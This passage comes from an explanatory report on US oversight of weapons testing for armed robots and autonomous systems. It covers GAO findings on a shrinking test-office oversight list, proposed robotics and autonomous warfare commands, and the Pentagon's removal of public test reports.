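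Remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly for ordinary reasons such as finished tests and cancelled weapons. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast purchasing route, and staff feared that the services could use such routes to avoid some tests. An armed UGV bought that way might never be added to the list, and the office reviews plans for validating simulations only for listed programmes. GAO described a higher risk of undocumented faults, but it didn't identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a fault.

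The services still have their own test agencies, which plan and run operational tests under the manuals and could carry out every stage of the campaign above. But these agencies belong to the services that want the robots, so it is useful for an outside office to ask why a trial had no 3-second windows or why the disputed scenes were dropped.

A Senate bill could bring buyer and tester even closer together. According to the National Law Review, it would create a robotics command with its own operational test authority, though the House hadn't adopted the provision. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has a similar purpose, and its approved mission includes working with industry to build unmanned weapons quickly. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority, according to the Pentagon memo that Vincent obtained, but it isn't clear whether that would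 include authority over tests.

The Pentagon's test office has removed its annual reports from public view, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that public reports help get dangerous faults fixed.

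The official's worry is reasonable for an approval test. An enemy who read that operators fail when three nominations arrive at once would know to send men across the lane in threes. The Pentagon could keep those details secret and still publish how many operators and scenes it used, which kinds of people it put in front of the gun, the limit officials had set, and whether the robot met it.
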